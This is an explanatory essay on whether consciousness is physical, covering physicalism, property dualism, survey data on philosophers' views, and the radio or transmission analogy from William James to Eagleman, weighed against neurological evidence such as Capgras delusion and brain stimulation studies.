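# Does consciousness require non-physical properties? Physicalism, property dualism and the radio analogy

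## What does it mean to say that consciousness is physical or non-physical?

The mind–body problem is how minds relate to bodies and the rest of the material world. Physicalists, also called materialists, think that everything, including the mind, is physical or at least nothing over and above the physical. Dualists think that mind and matter are fundamentally different. Idealists think that matter is fundamentally mental. The dispute is very old. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dualism* (2003), dualist ideas about the soul appear in the Upanishads and Plato, and materialist ones in the Indian Carvaka school and Epicurus. René Descartes gave the problem its modern form in the 17th century, when he combined dualism with a mechanical picture of nature. Materialism became the leading view among philosophers only in the second half of the 20th century.

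The article on the subject in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes a dilemma. If the mind is not physical, as dualists hold, it is hard to see how a decision could move an arm. If the mind is physical, as physicalists hold, it is hard to see how anything in the brain could account for conscious experience.

### Phenomenal consciousness

"Consciousness" has several meanings, but this debate is mainly about phenomenal consciousness. A state is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like, for the subject, to be in it, as there is when someone has a toothache or sees a ripe tomato. The felt character of such a state, such as how the toothache hurts or how the red looks, is a phenomenal property, or quale (plural qualia). Some philosophers build more into the definition of "qualia", such as being non-physical, but the argument is easier to follow if the definition leaves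 that open.

Phenomenal consciousness differs from thought. People solve problems without being aware of the steps, and a dull ache can continue without the person thinking about it. It also seems to differ from attention, since a driver deep in conversation still seems to see the road. And it differs from report, since a paralysed patient may feel pain and be unable to tell anyone, while a recording of the words "that hurts" feels nothing. The philosopher Ned Block uses the term "access consciousness" for information that is available to a person's further cognitive processing. It is an open question whether people ever have experiences without this kind of access. *An academic survey on theoretical foundations, common assumptions and the current state*, by Francken, Beerendonk and colleagues, surveyed 166 consciousness researchers who had attended the field's annual conference in 2018 or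 2019, and 60.6% thought that they do.

Neuroscientists have made progress on how the brain discriminates stimuli, stores information and controls behaviour. David Chalmers called these the "easy" problems because solving one means finding the mechanism that performs the function. His "hard problem" is why performing any such function is accompanied by experience.

### What counts as physical

Roughly, physicalism is the thesis that everything is physical, but its meaning depends on how "physical" is defined. The word could refer to whatever current physics describes, such as mass, charge, spin and fields. It could also refer to whatever a completed physics would describe, or to whatever properties a full account of ordinary objects such as stones and tables would need.

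The first two readings face a dilemma described by the philosopher of science Carl Hempel. Daniel Stoljar's *Hempel's Dilemma* presents it as an argument with three premises. The first is that if the physical properties are those on physicists' current list, physicalism is false. That list is almost certainly incomplete, and physicists will presumably some day add a property F that neither appears on it nor follows from anything on it. F would then not be physical in the sense defined. The second premise is that if the physical properties are those of an ideal, finished physics, nobody knows what physicalists are asserting, because nobody knows what that theory contains. It would then make no sense to believe or deny physicalism. The third premise is that these are the only two options. It follows that physicalism is either false or a thesis whose content nobody knows.

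Stoljar rejects the third premise, using impetus as a counterexample. Medieval natural philosophers thought that a thrower gives a stone a power that keeps it moving until air and weight wear the power down. Nothing has impetus, so it is not on the current list, and a true final physics will not include it either. Yet impetus is plainly a physical property, though a fictitious one. So being on one of those two lists cannot be what makes a property physical. This does seem to defeat the dilemma as stated, but it does not explain what does make a property physical.

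Dualists face this difficulty too, because they need to know what "physical" means in order to deny that consciousness is physical. Firt, Hemmo and Shenker (2022) argue in *Hempel's Dilemma* that if the dilemma counts against physicalism at all, it counts equally against other theories.

The reading of "physical" that starts from ordinary objects does not depend on the state of physics. But Frank Jackson, who proposed it, noticed that it would make physicalism true even if panpsychists are right that all matter has some simple form of experience. Few physicalists would want that result. It follows because a full account of a stone would then mention experience, so experience would count as physical.

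The usual response to these difficulties, defended by David Papineau and Barbara Montero, is to define the physical as whatever is not fundamentally mental. The word "fundamentally" is needed because a physicalist who thinks that pain is a brain state thinks that pain is both mental and physical. Physicalism then claims that the basic ingredients of the world include no minds or experiences, and that minds exist because of how those ingredients are arranged. Physicists could add new basic ingredients to their theories without refuting physicalism, as long as those ingredients were not themselves mental.

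The definition would count some odd things as physical. One is the "vital force" that biologists once believed in, but this doesn't matter in a debate about consciousness. Another is a hidden nature of matter that was neither mental nor described by physicists. This case matters more, because it means that whether certain intermediate views are versions of physicalism depends partly on the definition chosen.

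### Things, properties and predicates

People can be dualists about different things. Descartes was a dualist about substances, meaning things that can exist by themselves. A haircut is not a substance, because it cannot exist without hair. Descartes thought a mind could exist without any body, so he counted it as a substance. Philosophers also use "substance" to mean a single, unified thing that lasts through time, and the traditional soul is a substance in both senses.

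A property is a feature that a thing has, such as having a mass of two kilograms or being in pain. Property dualists hold that some mental properties are neither physical nor necessitated by the physical. They need not believe in souls, because they can hold that an ordinary human body has the pain and that the painfulness is a non-physical feature of that body. Some philosophers define property dualism so that it also rejects souls, but Chalmers's broader definition is more useful. He uses the term for the view that there are non-physical properties, whether or not there are also souls.

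Finally, a predicate is a piece of language, such as "is water" or "is a hurricane". Something is water if and only if it is H2O, so a chemist can replace "is water" with "is H2O" and lose nothing. No description in chemistry or physics can replace "is a hurricane" in this way, because hurricanes do not all share one detailed physical make-up, and we group them by what they do. Currency devaluations are an even clearer example. One government may devalue by printed decree and another by electronic message, and the two events need have no interesting physical feature in common. Economists therefore need a vocabulary that physics cannot supply, but nobody concludes that a devaluation contains an extra, non-physical ingredient.

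Many philosophers think that no neurological phrase is equivalent to the word "pain", just as no phrase in physics is equivalent to "hurricane". This is a dualism of predicates, and physicalists can accept it because every single pain may still be some event in a nervous system, as Donald Davidson held. Confusingly, this view is sometimes called "property dualism". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes it from property dualism proper by whether the irreducible vocabulary is just another way of describing what is already there, or whether its use requires something more to be there.

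Dualism requires more than a difference between mental and physical properties. An appeals court's power over lower courts is probably not identical with any property in physics, but a world physically just like ours, down to every document and every judge's brain, would contain a court with that power. Non-reductive physicalists think mental properties are likewise distinct from physical properties but wholly fixed by them. Property dualists deny that the physical facts fix the facts about experience.

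### Five relations between a pain and a pattern of firing

Suppose that people feel a certain kind of pain when, and only when, neurons in their brains fire in a certain pattern. This correlation does not explain why the pain and the pattern occur together, so a substance dualist can accept it as readily as a physicalist.

A neuroscientist might go further and claim that the firing causes the pain. Causes are ordinarily distinct from their effects, as a spark is distinct from the explosion it sets off. So anyone who means the claim literally treats the firing and the pain as two things, and disagrees with those who think the pain is the firing. Scientists who say that the brain "produces" consciousness often mean something looser, but the word suggests two things, and dualists readily take it literally.

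The mental supervenes on the physical if there can be no mental difference without a physical difference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Physicalism* (2001) illustrates this with David Lewis's example of pictures made of dots. Two such pictures cannot differ in overall properties, such as symmetry or clutter, unless they differ somewhere in their dots. Likewise, if pain supervenes on the physical, two people cannot differ in whether they are in pain unless they also differ physically. Supervenience still allows two physically different creatures to feel exactly the same pain, just as two different arrangements of dots can both be symmetrical.

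The claim that a physical duplicate of a person in pain cannot lack pain has a weaker and a stronger reading. On the weaker reading, the duplicate is also in pain wherever the laws of our universe apply. Many property dualists accept this, because they think that basic psychophysical laws tie experiences to brain states. On the stronger reading, the duplicate is in pain in every possible world, that is, in every way that things could have been, including ways with different laws. Physicalists need the stronger reading. On one standard formulation, physicalism is true of our world if and only if every possible world that duplicates ours physically duplicates it in all respects. The physical facts would then settle the facts about experience, just as the placement of the dots in a picture settles whether the picture is symmetrical. If property dualists are right, the physical facts do not settle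 the facts about experience, and a world with the same neural firing and no pain is possible. This is why philosophers argue so much about the "zombie", an imagined physical duplicate of a person without experience.

Even the stronger version may not be enough for physicalism. The philosopher Kit Fine pointed out that the set whose only member is Socrates exists in exactly those possible worlds where Socrates does, although a set is a very different kind of thing from a man. Similarly, one could hold that pains are non-physical even though the physical facts necessitate them. Some philosophers reply that this is incoherent, because wholly distinct things cannot be necessarily connected. More often, philosophers accept the point and look for a closer relation than necessitation.

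Saying that consciousness is physical may mean that physical things constitute it. A particular hurricane consists of moving air and water, and a particular pain might consist of neurons firing. This claim goes beyond supervenience because it specifies what the pain is made of, but it allows pains in other animals to be made of something else. Many philosophers also distinguish constitution from identity, because a lump of clay can be older than the statue it constitutes.

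If a pain is identical with the firing of certain neurons, there is one thing with two names, and whatever is true of the pain is true of the firing. The usual comparison is with the temperature of a gas, which scientists have identified with the mean kinetic energy of its molecules. A philosopher may assert the identity of types (this kind of pain is this kind of firing, wherever it occurs) or only of tokens (each individual pain is some physical event or other). The token version is weak enough that a property dualist can accept it and add that some of these physical events have non-physical features as well. A philosopher who holds either version still accepts that pain exists, just as chemists still accepted that water exists after they identified it as H2O.

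*Lay Perspectives on the Physical and Nonphysical Nature of Consciousness* (2025) compares laypeople's views of consciousness and digestion. Participants judged whether each consists of something physical, whether a physical basis is necessary and sufficient for it, and whether it interacts with the physical world. They generally treated digestion as physical, but their judgments about consciousness were mixed.

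### The main positions

*A landscape of consciousness* (Kuhn, 2024) arranges theories roughly from physicalist to non-physicalist and divides materialism alone into ten families. Eight positions are enough for most of the philosophical argument.

| Position | What a pain is | Is consciousness physical? |
|---|---|---|
| Identity theory | A type of brain state | Yes |
| Functionalism | A state with a certain causal role: injury brings it about, and it brings about distress and avoidance | Usually yes, since most functionalists think that physical states play the role |
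| Eliminativism or illusionism | A brain state that seems to have a special felt character but does not | There are no phenomenal properties, so nothing non-physical remains |
| Property dualism | A state with a felt character that the physical facts do not necessitate | No |
| Substance dualism | A state of a non-physical mind | No |
| Russellian monism | A state that depends on the inner nature of matter, about which physics is silent | Disputed |
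| Panpsychism | An experience related in some way to simpler experience in the basic constituents of matter | No, if "physical" means not fundamentally mental |
| Idealism | A state of mind in a world that is mental throughout | No; matter itself is mental |

Some rows overlap. Many Russellian monists are panpsychists because they think the inner nature of matter is a simple kind of experience. Functionalism is compatible with dualism in principle, since something non-physical could fill a causal role, but nearly everyone counts it as a physicalist view.

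### How philosophers and scientists divide

The best evidence on what philosophers believe comes from the PhilPapers Survey, which David Bourget and David Chalmers ran online in October and November 2020. They invited 7,685 philosophers from departments around the world, but outside the main English-speaking countries they invited only those who publish in English. Of these, 1,785 (23%) completed the survey, and a large majority identified with the analytic tradition. Everybody received the same forty questions. The question about consciousness was an extra one, assigned at random to a sixth of the participants and optional for the rest, and 1,020 people answered it.

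In PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, 33.0% of the 1,020 respondents accept or lean towards functionalism, 22.0% dualism, 13.3% identity theory, 7.6% panpsychism and 4.5% eliminativism. The options did not include idealism or Russellian monism, and 29% gave some other kind of answer. The three physicalist options add up to 51%, the figure usually quoted for materialism, but this may count some respondents twice because they could endorse more than one option. Only 45% chose a physicalist option and no other, so the true share is between 45% and 51%.

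When 1,733 people answered a simpler question about the mind in general, the results were similar, with 51.9% favoring physicalism and 32.1% favoring non-physicalism. More surprisingly, 62.4% of the 998 people who answered a question about the hard problem think there is one. Many philosophers must therefore think the hard problem is real without thinking it refutes physicalism.

Scientists lean towards physicalism too, though the evidence is weaker. *Divergent philosophical commitments in neuroscience* (Navarro-Peña, Arrondo and colleagues, 2026) analyses the answers of 2,657 researchers, out of 280,225 emailed in the spring of 2025. Respondents said whether they agreed with statements that avoided technical terms. Of these respondents, 64% agreed, at least partially, that all mental activity is reducible to the functioning of the brain. But 37% agreed that a human being is made up of two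 interacting realities, one physical and one mental, and 43% that mental activity is not entirely reducible to the nervous system. Since 64% and 43% add up to more than 100%, at least one respondent in twenty must have agreed both that mental activity is wholly reducible and that it is not. This is partly because "reducible" can mean either that mental states are brain states or that neuroscientists could explain them, and one can believe either without the other. With a response rate of 1.39%, the sample may also over-represent people who already cared about the question.

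Francken and colleagues surveyed a smaller group, made up of specialists. Of these, 67.5% thought that a full account of functions and behaviour would leave something about consciousness unexplained, and 67.3% thought that a complete biophysical explanation is possible, so at least a third must have given both answers. The answers are compatible if what a purely functional account leaves out is biological, which is roughly what an identity theorist would expect. The researchers warn, however, that their question about functions could be read in more than one way.

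## Does dependence on the brain show that consciousness is brain activity?

A blow to the head can knock a person out, an anaesthetic can take away pain, and alcohol can change a mood. Hardly anyone in the debate denies that consciousness depends on the brain in this way. Many people think this dependence proves that the brain produces consciousness, or that consciousness just is something the brain does. A common reply is that the voices from a radio depend on the radio just as closely, although the programme comes from somewhere else.

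### Eagleman's story

The neuroscientist David Eagleman told the best-known version of the radio analogy in his book *Incognito* (2011). A man in the Kalahari who has never heard of radio finds a transistor radio in the sand, turns the knobs and hears voices. He finds that removing some wires stops the voices, while removing others garbles them or makes them fainter. The man, whom Eagleman calls a "radio materialist", concludes that the voices depend entirely on the circuitry, and he spends his life studying how arrangements of wire create them. When a young person asks how loops of wire could hold a conversation, he admits that he doesn't know but expects to find out soon.

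The finder's observations are all correct. He goes wrong because he does not know that distant towers send out electromagnetic waves, and even if he guessed this, he would have no instrument to prove it.

In a passage quoted on the website Reality Sandwich, Eagleman says that the brain could be a receiver, like a radio, and that nothing in current science rules this out, but he writes, "I'm not asserting that the brain is like a radio". He wants scientists to keep considering the idea until there is evidence either way. Jeffrey Kripal, a professor of religious studies whose essay the same website excerpts, goes further. He thinks the history of religions contains many clues that suggest, but hardly prove, that the brain sometimes picks up a "transhuman signal".

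The fact that nothing rules an idea out is only weak support for it. *The Brain Is Not a Receiver* (2014), a practising neurologist's reply to Eagleman's passage, compares the receiver theory to the belief that an invisible fairy lives in the wall and flies out to light the lamp whenever anyone flips the switch. Nobody can disprove this, but the physics of circuits explains the lamp without it. The comparison is fair for abilities such as speech, where neuroscientists can describe much of the mechanism, but less fair for phenomenal consciousness. Nobody has an agreed account of how neural firing leads to felt pain comparable to the account of how a current heats a filament. The neurologist also argues that the effects of brain damage rule out a receiver, but that argument depends on the details of how brains behave.

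### William James's three kinds of function

The argument is more than a century older than Eagleman's book. The American psychologist and philosopher William James made it in an 1897 lecture at Harvard, published the next year as *Human Immortality*. He accepted for the sake of argument that thought is a function of the brain, and asked whether thought must therefore end when the brain dies. He answered that it need not, because "function" can mean at least three things.

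When people say that steam is a function of the kettle, or light a function of the electric circuit, they mean that the object creates its effect. James called this productive function. If consciousness is a productive function of the brain, it must end when the brain does.

A crossbow trigger, by contrast, removes the obstacle that holds the string, and the bow springs back to its natural shape. The trigger makes the shot possible but supplies none of the force, so James called its function releasing or permissive.

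Coloured glass and prisms have a transmissive function. The glass lets some colours through and the prism bends light along a certain path, but neither makes any light. James thought the keys of an organ work similarly. They open the pipes and let air out of the air chest. The organ turns this air into different sounds but doesn't create the air.

James suggested that the brain might be like the coloured glass. Consciousness would already exist behind the visible world, and each brain would let a little of it through in a limited and distorted form. An active brain would admit a lot, a sleeping brain much less, and a dead brain none. Every change in the brain would still bring a change in the person's mind, so physiologists would find the same things they find now.

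James expected his audience to object that production is the simpler and more scientific idea. He replied that science, strictly understood, records only "concomitant variation", meaning that when activity in one part of the brain changes, a certain kind of experience changes too. He argued that production and transmission both add metaphysics to that record, and that nobody can describe how either would work. We can understand how a kettle makes steam, because water and steam are both molecules in motion. But brain and consciousness seem so unlike each other that for the brain to produce consciousness would be "as great a miracle" as for thought to come from nothing. James concluded that the two theories were exactly on a par, at least for the purposes of debate.

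This understates what experiments can show. When the finder pulls a wire and the voices stop, he learns that pulling the wire stopped them, not just that wires and voices vary together. James allowed for this, since he called the brain the independent variable. But a cause can be a trigger or a filter rather than a source, so his main point still holds.

His claim that the theories are on a par is more doubtful. It rests on an assumption, which he stated in a note, that feelings and physical things are made of different kinds of stuff. He thought this left only three possible theories. The brain might create the stuff of mind, combine scattered particles of it, or separate a portion from something larger, as the transmission theory holds. The list omits the identity theory. If a pain is a pattern of neural firing, the brain does not have to create or admit a second kind of stuff, and there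 is no miracle of production to explain.

James also thought the transmission theory had some advantages. Consciousness would already exist, so it would not have to arise afresh in every brain. But each brain would still have to let it through by some unknown process, so it is not obvious that the theory leaves less to explain. James added that the theory fits the idea of a "threshold", which he took from the German physicist Gustav Fechner. Fechner held that activity in the nervous system must reach a certain level before consciousness occurs, and James pictured this as a barrier that rises and falls. A threshold fits the theory that the brain produces consciousness equally well, since producing something can also require a minimum level of activity, just as water must reach a certain temperature before a kettle boils.

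James thought the transmission theory could explain premonitions, apparitions of the dying, and mediums who seemed to know things they could not have learned through the senses. If such knowledge already exists outside the brain, a lowered barrier would let it in. This would be the theory's most important advantage if some of the reports were true. James was convinced that they were, but the reports give no support to the theory for readers who aren't convinced. He also counted it as an advantage that the theory is compatible with life after death, which may be a reason to hope that the theory is true but isn't evidence for it.

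Many critics objected that if the brain lets through part of a larger consciousness, then only the larger consciousness survives death, not the person. In a preface to a later printing, James replied that there could be any number of minds beyond the brain. Each might be a larger and truer version of an earthly person and might keep a record of that person's life, as a chequebook keeps the stubs. He also admitted that the metaphor of transmission "throws no light" on how the process works.

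### From filters to radios

The idea that the body restricts the mind is older than James. He quoted Immanuel Kant, who had written that the body might be a condition that restricts our thinking rather than its cause. He also quoted at length from *Riddles of the Sphinx* (1891) by the philosopher F. C. S. Schiller, who held that matter limits the consciousness it encases, with a simple organism letting little intelligence through and a complex one letting through more. Schiller argued that if a man loses consciousness when his brain is injured, we can explain this equally well by saying that the injury destroyed the mechanism through which consciousness showed itself or that it destroyed the seat of consciousness.

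Schiller thought that no evidence for materialism could count against this explanation. Yet he also thought that some evidence supported it, such as patients sometimes recovering lost abilities when other parts of the brain take over. These claims are inconsistent, because if recovery makes a theory more probable, then by the rules of probability a failure to recover must make it less probable.

In *Matter and Memory* (1896), the French philosopher Henri Bergson compared consciousness and the brain to a coat and the nail it hangs on. The coat falls if the nail is pulled out, but we can't infer the coat's shape from the nail's. Art and Popular Culture's *Matter and Memory*, an encyclopedia entry on the book, quotes his claim that the brain helps people recall useful memories but does more to keep all the others out of mind. According to Psi Encyclopedia's *Henri Bergson*, this view became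 known as the filter theory.

Aldous Huxley took up the idea in *The Doors of Perception* (1954), after an experiment with the drug mescaline. He described the brain as a "reducing valve" that lets through only as much of a "Mind at Large" as an animal needs to survive. In *Unifying Theories of Psychedelic Drug Effects*, Swanson (2018) counts filtration among the early theories of these drugs and finds a similar idea in many recent ones. These recent theories hold that psychedelics disturb brain processes that normally constrain perception, thought and the sense of self. But in them the brain constrains its own activity, so a scientist can speak of a filter without believing that consciousness has a source outside the brain.

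None of these comparisons involves a radio. When James lectured, Guglielmo Marconi had only just begun to send Morse code by wireless, and regular broadcasts of speech were more than twenty years away. The word "receiver" is older than radio, however, and James quoted Ralph Waldo Emerson's remark that we lie in the lap of an immense intelligence, "which makes us receivers of its truth".

People first used waves to explain telepathy, which differs from the transmission theory of consciousness. Shure (2018), in *Brain Waves, A Cultural History*, traces the term "brain wave" to an 1869 theory that explained apparent thought transference by undulations in the ether, the medium that physicists then believed carried light. This was almost twenty years before Heinrich Hertz produced radio waves in a laboratory. The comparison became popular once radio broadcasting began, and in 1924 *Scientific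 American* reported on an attempt to transfer thoughts from a broadcasting studio. By 1948 it was familiar enough for The Philosopher's *Some Consequences of Telepathy* to dismiss both wireless and pigeon post as "patently absurd" analogies for telepathy. Telepathy would be a signal between two minds, each of which could still be the product of its own brain. According to the transmission theory, a brain receives the mind we think of as its own.

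The physicist and radio pioneer Oliver Lodge held a similar view. In 1913 he told the British Association for the Advancement of Science that personality outlives the body, and that memory and affection need matter only in order to show themselves here and now (Mussell, 2020, *Body Separates*). He later proposed that everyone has a second body made of ether. But his technological comparison for the work of mediums was two operators relaying messages over a poor telephone line, which again concerns messages from one mind to another.

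It is hard to say who first compared the brain to a radio in Eagleman's sense. *William James, Gustav Fechner, and Early Psychophysics* (2011) reports that James elsewhere likened the brain's transmissive function to a "Marconi station". James died in 1910, so this would be a very early example. Kripal also credits Bergson with the radio analogy, but *Matter and Memory* came out before there were any broadcasts, and later scholars described its view of the mind as a radio theory. More recently, some writers have used television instead. Philosophical Eggs' *Is the Brain a Transmitter?*, which defends James, quotes the biologist Rupert Sheldrake's suggestion in 2012 that the brain tunes in to memories rather than storing them. Sheldrake pointed out that cutting a wire in a television's sound circuits would silence the set but would not show that the wire had contained the sounds.

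### The argument step by step

The radio story is a reply to an argument of roughly this form:

1. Changes to the brain change conscious experience, and enough damage to the brain seems to end it.
2. Whenever changes to one thing affect another in this way, the one produces the other or is identical with it.
3. Therefore the brain produces consciousness, or consciousness is identical with brain activity.

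The reply attacks the general principle in the second premise:

4. Changes to a radio change the voices, and enough damage to the radio ends them.
5. The radio does not produce the voices and is not identical with them.
6. Therefore the principle is false, and the facts about the brain do not by themselves establish the conclusion.

One counterexample refutes a principle that is supposed to hold without exception, so the reply works if the voices depend on the radio and the radio doesn't produce them. But "the voices" could mean the sound in the room or the speech in the studio, and neither meets both conditions. The sound depends on the radio, but the radio produces it, using a battery and a loudspeaker. The radio doesn't produce the speech, but the speech doesn't depend on the radio either, since the announcer carries on talking if somebody smashes the set.

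James's coloured glass is a clearer counterexample than the radio because it avoids this difficulty. The patch of light on a church floor depends on the window, and closing a shutter would end it. But the light came from the sun, so the window did not produce it, and the light is not the window. The principle is therefore false, since dependence does not entail production or identity.

The ambiguity matters again when we apply the radio analogy to the mind. If a toothache corresponds to the sound in the room, then the brain makes the toothache with the help of a signal from outside. If it corresponds to the broadcast, then the toothache exists somewhere whether or not any brain receives it, which is a much stranger claim. The same question arises about James's organ, where a toothache could correspond to the air, which is there before anyone touches the keys, or to the tune, which is not.

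A physicalist can accept all of this and still hold that physicalism is the best explanation of the dependence, though not that the dependence proves physicalism. The reply also does not make transmission likely. Suppose the finder had come across a music box instead of a radio. Removing its parts would also have garbled or stopped the tune, even though nothing was coming in from outside. He therefore cannot tell whether he has a radio or a music box by removing parts and listening to what happens.

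Probability theory makes the point more exactly. Let E be the evidence that consciousness depends on the brain, T the transmission theory and P the production theory. Then

(odds of T against P, given E) = (odds before E) × (probability of E if T is true ÷ probability of E if P is true).

If the two theories make E equally probable, the last factor is 1 and the odds don't change. Someone who began by thinking production twenty times as likely as transmission should still think so after hearing about the radio. The odds can change only if more detailed evidence fits one theory better than the other. The starting odds depend partly on how much each theory assumes, and transmission is at a disadvantage because it needs both a source of consciousness beyond the brain and some way for the brain to let it in. James would answer that production needs something just as mysterious, the creation of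 consciousness out of matter. That is a reasonable answer to someone who thinks the brain creates a second kind of stuff, but it doesn't count against the identity theory.

### Which theories does the analogy fit?

A broadcast exists before anyone turns on the radio and continues after the radio breaks, so the analogy suggests that consciousness can exist without a brain. This fits both substance dualism and idealism. James was pleased that the transmission theory agreed with the idealist idea of one infinite mind that appears in the world as many finite ones.

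Property dualists don't have to claim that the brain receives consciousness from elsewhere. They can consistently hold that no pain occurs without a brain and that all of a person's experiences end for good at death. If psychophysical laws tie experiences to brain states, as many of them think, a working brain gives rise to experience without receiving it. In James's terms, this is a production theory. Evidence that the brain is not a receiver would therefore not count against this kind of property dualism. Any ordinary cause and effect shows that one thing can depend on another without being identical to it, so property dualists don't need the radio analogy to make that point.

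The analogy also contains no example of a non-physical property, since radio waves are as physical as the radio. Two exactly similar radios could play different programmes in different cities, so the voices do not supervene on the radio alone. But they do supervene on the physical facts as a whole, because the programmes could not differ without some difference in the radios, the waves or their surroundings. The finder would therefore be right to conclude that the voices involve something outside the radio, but wrong to think it was non-physical.

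A physicalist could even believe that the brain is a receiver. *William James, Gustav Fechner, and Early Psychophysics* describes the biomedical engineer Paul Nuñez's proposal, which he called highly speculative, that brains might act as antennas for "an unknown physical field or other entity" that could be called Mind. If such a field were not fundamentally mental, consciousness would depend on something outside the head and still be physical, but if the field were itself a mind, physicalism would be false. So proof that the brain receives a signal would not settle whether consciousness is physical unless we also knew what the signal was.

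### How the finder could learn the truth

The person who finds the radio in Eagleman's analogy experiments only on its inside and never changes its surroundings. He could learn much more by changing those too, even if he knew nothing about electromagnetism.

He might carry the radio into a deep cave, or shut it in a metal box, and notice that the voices fade even though every wire is in place. To check that the box isn't just muffling the sound, he could put a bird in it and listen. If he can still hear the bird, that suggests the radio needs something from outside. It wouldn't show that the voices come from outside, because a solar-powered music player would also fall silent in a closed box.

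A second radio would help the finder test whether the voices come from outside the box. Two sets tuned to the same station would play the same words at the same moment. Two recordings started together would do so too, so the finder could switch one set off for a few minutes. When switched back on, a recording would resume where it had stopped, but a radio would rejoin the programme at the point the other set had reached. If he then turned one dial, he would hear different voices from two sets with the same wiring. And if the voices described a flood in a distant valley and a traveller later confirmed it, information about the flood must have reached the box.

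He could also look for the signal with a different instrument. A long wire, a crystal and an earphone can pick up a strong station without a battery, so the energy for the sound must come from somewhere else. A loop of wire responds more strongly when it faces certain directions, so he could take bearings from two places, work out where the signal came from and walk to the tower. If the tower lost power, every radio in the region would go quiet at once, though nobody had touched their wiring.

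Eagleman is right that anyone who believed in invisible waves would at first bear the burden of proof. But a curious person could meet it, because a metal box can block a radio signal, many radios can receive the same signal, and other instruments can detect it.

A defender of transmission may reply that perhaps no box can block consciousness and no instrument can detect it. Each brain may also have its own source, as in the version James offered his critics, so that two brains never pick up the same programme. This theory is consistent, but it removes everything by which the finder could have told his radio from a music box, so the comparison with a radio no longer gives us a reason to think that the brain is a receiver. The case for transmission would have to rest on evidence from the brain itself, including whether damage and drugs affect it as we would expect them to affect a receiver.

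## Does the brain behave like a receiver?

The neurologist Steven Novella thinks the brain does not behave like a receiver. In *The Brain Is Not a Receiver*, he accepts that interfering with a television's wiring can blur the picture, lower the volume or change the channel. But he suggests that it couldn't turn a sitcom into a drama, give the characters different lines or make one of them twitch, because the story comes from the studio. If the brain were a receiver, damage should likewise weaken the mind, distort it or swap it for another, but not change the details of what a person thinks or does.

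Novella argues that the details do change. Damage to one circuit can convince people that their relatives are impostors, and damage to another can make them feel that they don't control their own hand. An epileptic seizure can bring on a smell, a sense of déjà vu or a particular piece of music, depending on where in the brain it occurs. Novella says he can examine a stroke patient and predict very accurately where a scan will show the damage.

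### What damage and stimulation change

People with the Capgras delusion believe that an identical-looking impostor has replaced someone they know, often a partner or relative. According to *Cognitive neuropsychiatric analysis of an additional large Capgras delusion case series*, the delusion is rare and occurs in both neurological and psychiatric illness. The most influential explanation starts from a different disorder, prosopagnosia, in which people cannot recognise familiar faces. Yet when some of these patients see a face they know, their skin conducts electricity slightly better, which is a sign of an emotional response. The brain therefore seems to have two routes for recognising a face, one conscious and one emotional.

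*A Mental Files Approach to Delusional Misidentification* describes Ellis and Young's proposal that Capgras is prosopagnosia in reverse. A man with Capgras sees that the woman in front of him looks exactly like his wife, but he doesn't have the feeling that normally comes with seeing her. Ellis and his colleagues later confirmed that Capgras patients lack the usual skin response to familiar faces.

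A missing feeling may not be enough to cause the delusion, since the man could instead conclude that something was wrong with him. *Capgras Delusion in Posterior Cortical Atrophy* discusses a study of stroke patients with similar delusions. Their damaged brain areas were connected to two other regions, one active when people find something familiar and the other when something violates their expectations. The patients may therefore have lost both the feeling of familiarity and the ability to reject a bizarre explanation for its absence. The theory is not settled. It assumes that patients still recognise faces normally, which Fiacconi, Barkley and colleagues (2014) set out to test in people with dementia in *Nature and extent of person recognition impairments associated with Capgras syndrome*.

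On any of these accounts, a man with Capgras may remember his wedding and describe his wife's face correctly, yet believe that the woman in his kitchen is someone else. In the radio analogy, this resembles a change to one line of the broadcast's script much more than it resembles poor reception.

Alien hand syndrome affects the sense of controlling one's own body. In *Alien hand syndrome in AIDS*, Caixeta, Maciel and colleagues (2007) describe a left-handed woman of 41 who lost control of her left hand. It would not open a door or hold an umbrella when she wanted it to, and it groped for things she did not need. She talked to the hand and fought it. The symptoms vary with where the brain is damaged. According to *Unraveling the mystery of alien hand syndrome*, damage to the bundle of fibres that joins the two halves of the brain tends to make one hand interfere with the other. Damage to a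 frontal area that helps start movements tends to cause compulsive grasping, and damage further back can make a limb rise by itself and feel foreign. These patterns are approximate, because most of the evidence comes from single cases and small series.

Schaefer, Heinze and Galazky (2010), in *Alien Hand Syndrome*, scanned a patient whose left hand sometimes moved as intended and sometimes moved against the patient's will. Both kinds of movement involved much the same brain areas, but the inferior frontal gyrus was active only during the unwanted ones. An alien hand can reach for objects and use them, and it is hard to say where these purposeful movements come from if such movements normally depend on commands from a mind outside the brain. A transmission theorist could say that the mind's commands were no longer reaching the hand, but that would explain a limp hand better than one that uses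 objects.

Electrodes provide more direct evidence, because the experimenter chooses when and where to intervene. Surgeons sometimes implant them in the brains of people with epilepsy to find where the seizures begin, and a weak current through them often causes an experience. *Causal Mapping of Bodily Awareness and Mesoscale Circuit Organization* (Lyu, Allen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 660 stimulation sites in 63 people, all in two regions on the inner surfaces of the brain's hemispheres. Nearly two-thirds of the sites produced nothing the patients could report. About 16% produced a sensation or movement in a definite part of the body. Another 13% produced something more complex, such as a feeling of floating in space, or foreboding combined with a feeling of being able to face whatever was coming.

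Stimulating sites a few millimetres apart could produce quite different experiences, or an experience at one site and none at the other. The researchers counted a response only if it recurred when they stimulated the site again and grew stronger with more current. Patients very rarely reported anything when the researchers only pretended to stimulate them. Whether a site produced a bodily experience depended largely on its connections to another region, the posterior insula.

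Masi (2023) argues in *An evidence-based critical review of the mind-brain identity theory* that inferring from such findings that the brain generates consciousness confuses correlation with causation. But researchers who switch a current on and off, like the finder who pulls out wires, learn about causes and not just correlations. Masi could still say that the current works by changing what the brain lets through, as turning a dial changes what a radio plays.

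### A signal for every circuit

Novella says a determined dualist could reply that each circuit receives its own signal. One signal would carry the feeling that a face is familiar and another the feeling of controlling a hand, so damage could remove either without affecting the other. An electrode would make a circuit behave as if its signal had arrived. Such a theory fits all the cases above.

But this leaves little that the signals are needed to explain. If a current from an electrode can make someone feel that they are floating, the circuit does not need a broadcast to produce that feeling. Novella argues that as dualists adjust their account of the signals to fit more of the evidence, they end up describing a brain that has all the circuitry needed to produce everything we observe about the mind. The signals are then as unnecessary as his fairy that lights the lamp. He adds that if the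 brain were a receiver, neuroscientists should by now have found mental abilities too complex for its circuitry to explain, and they have not.

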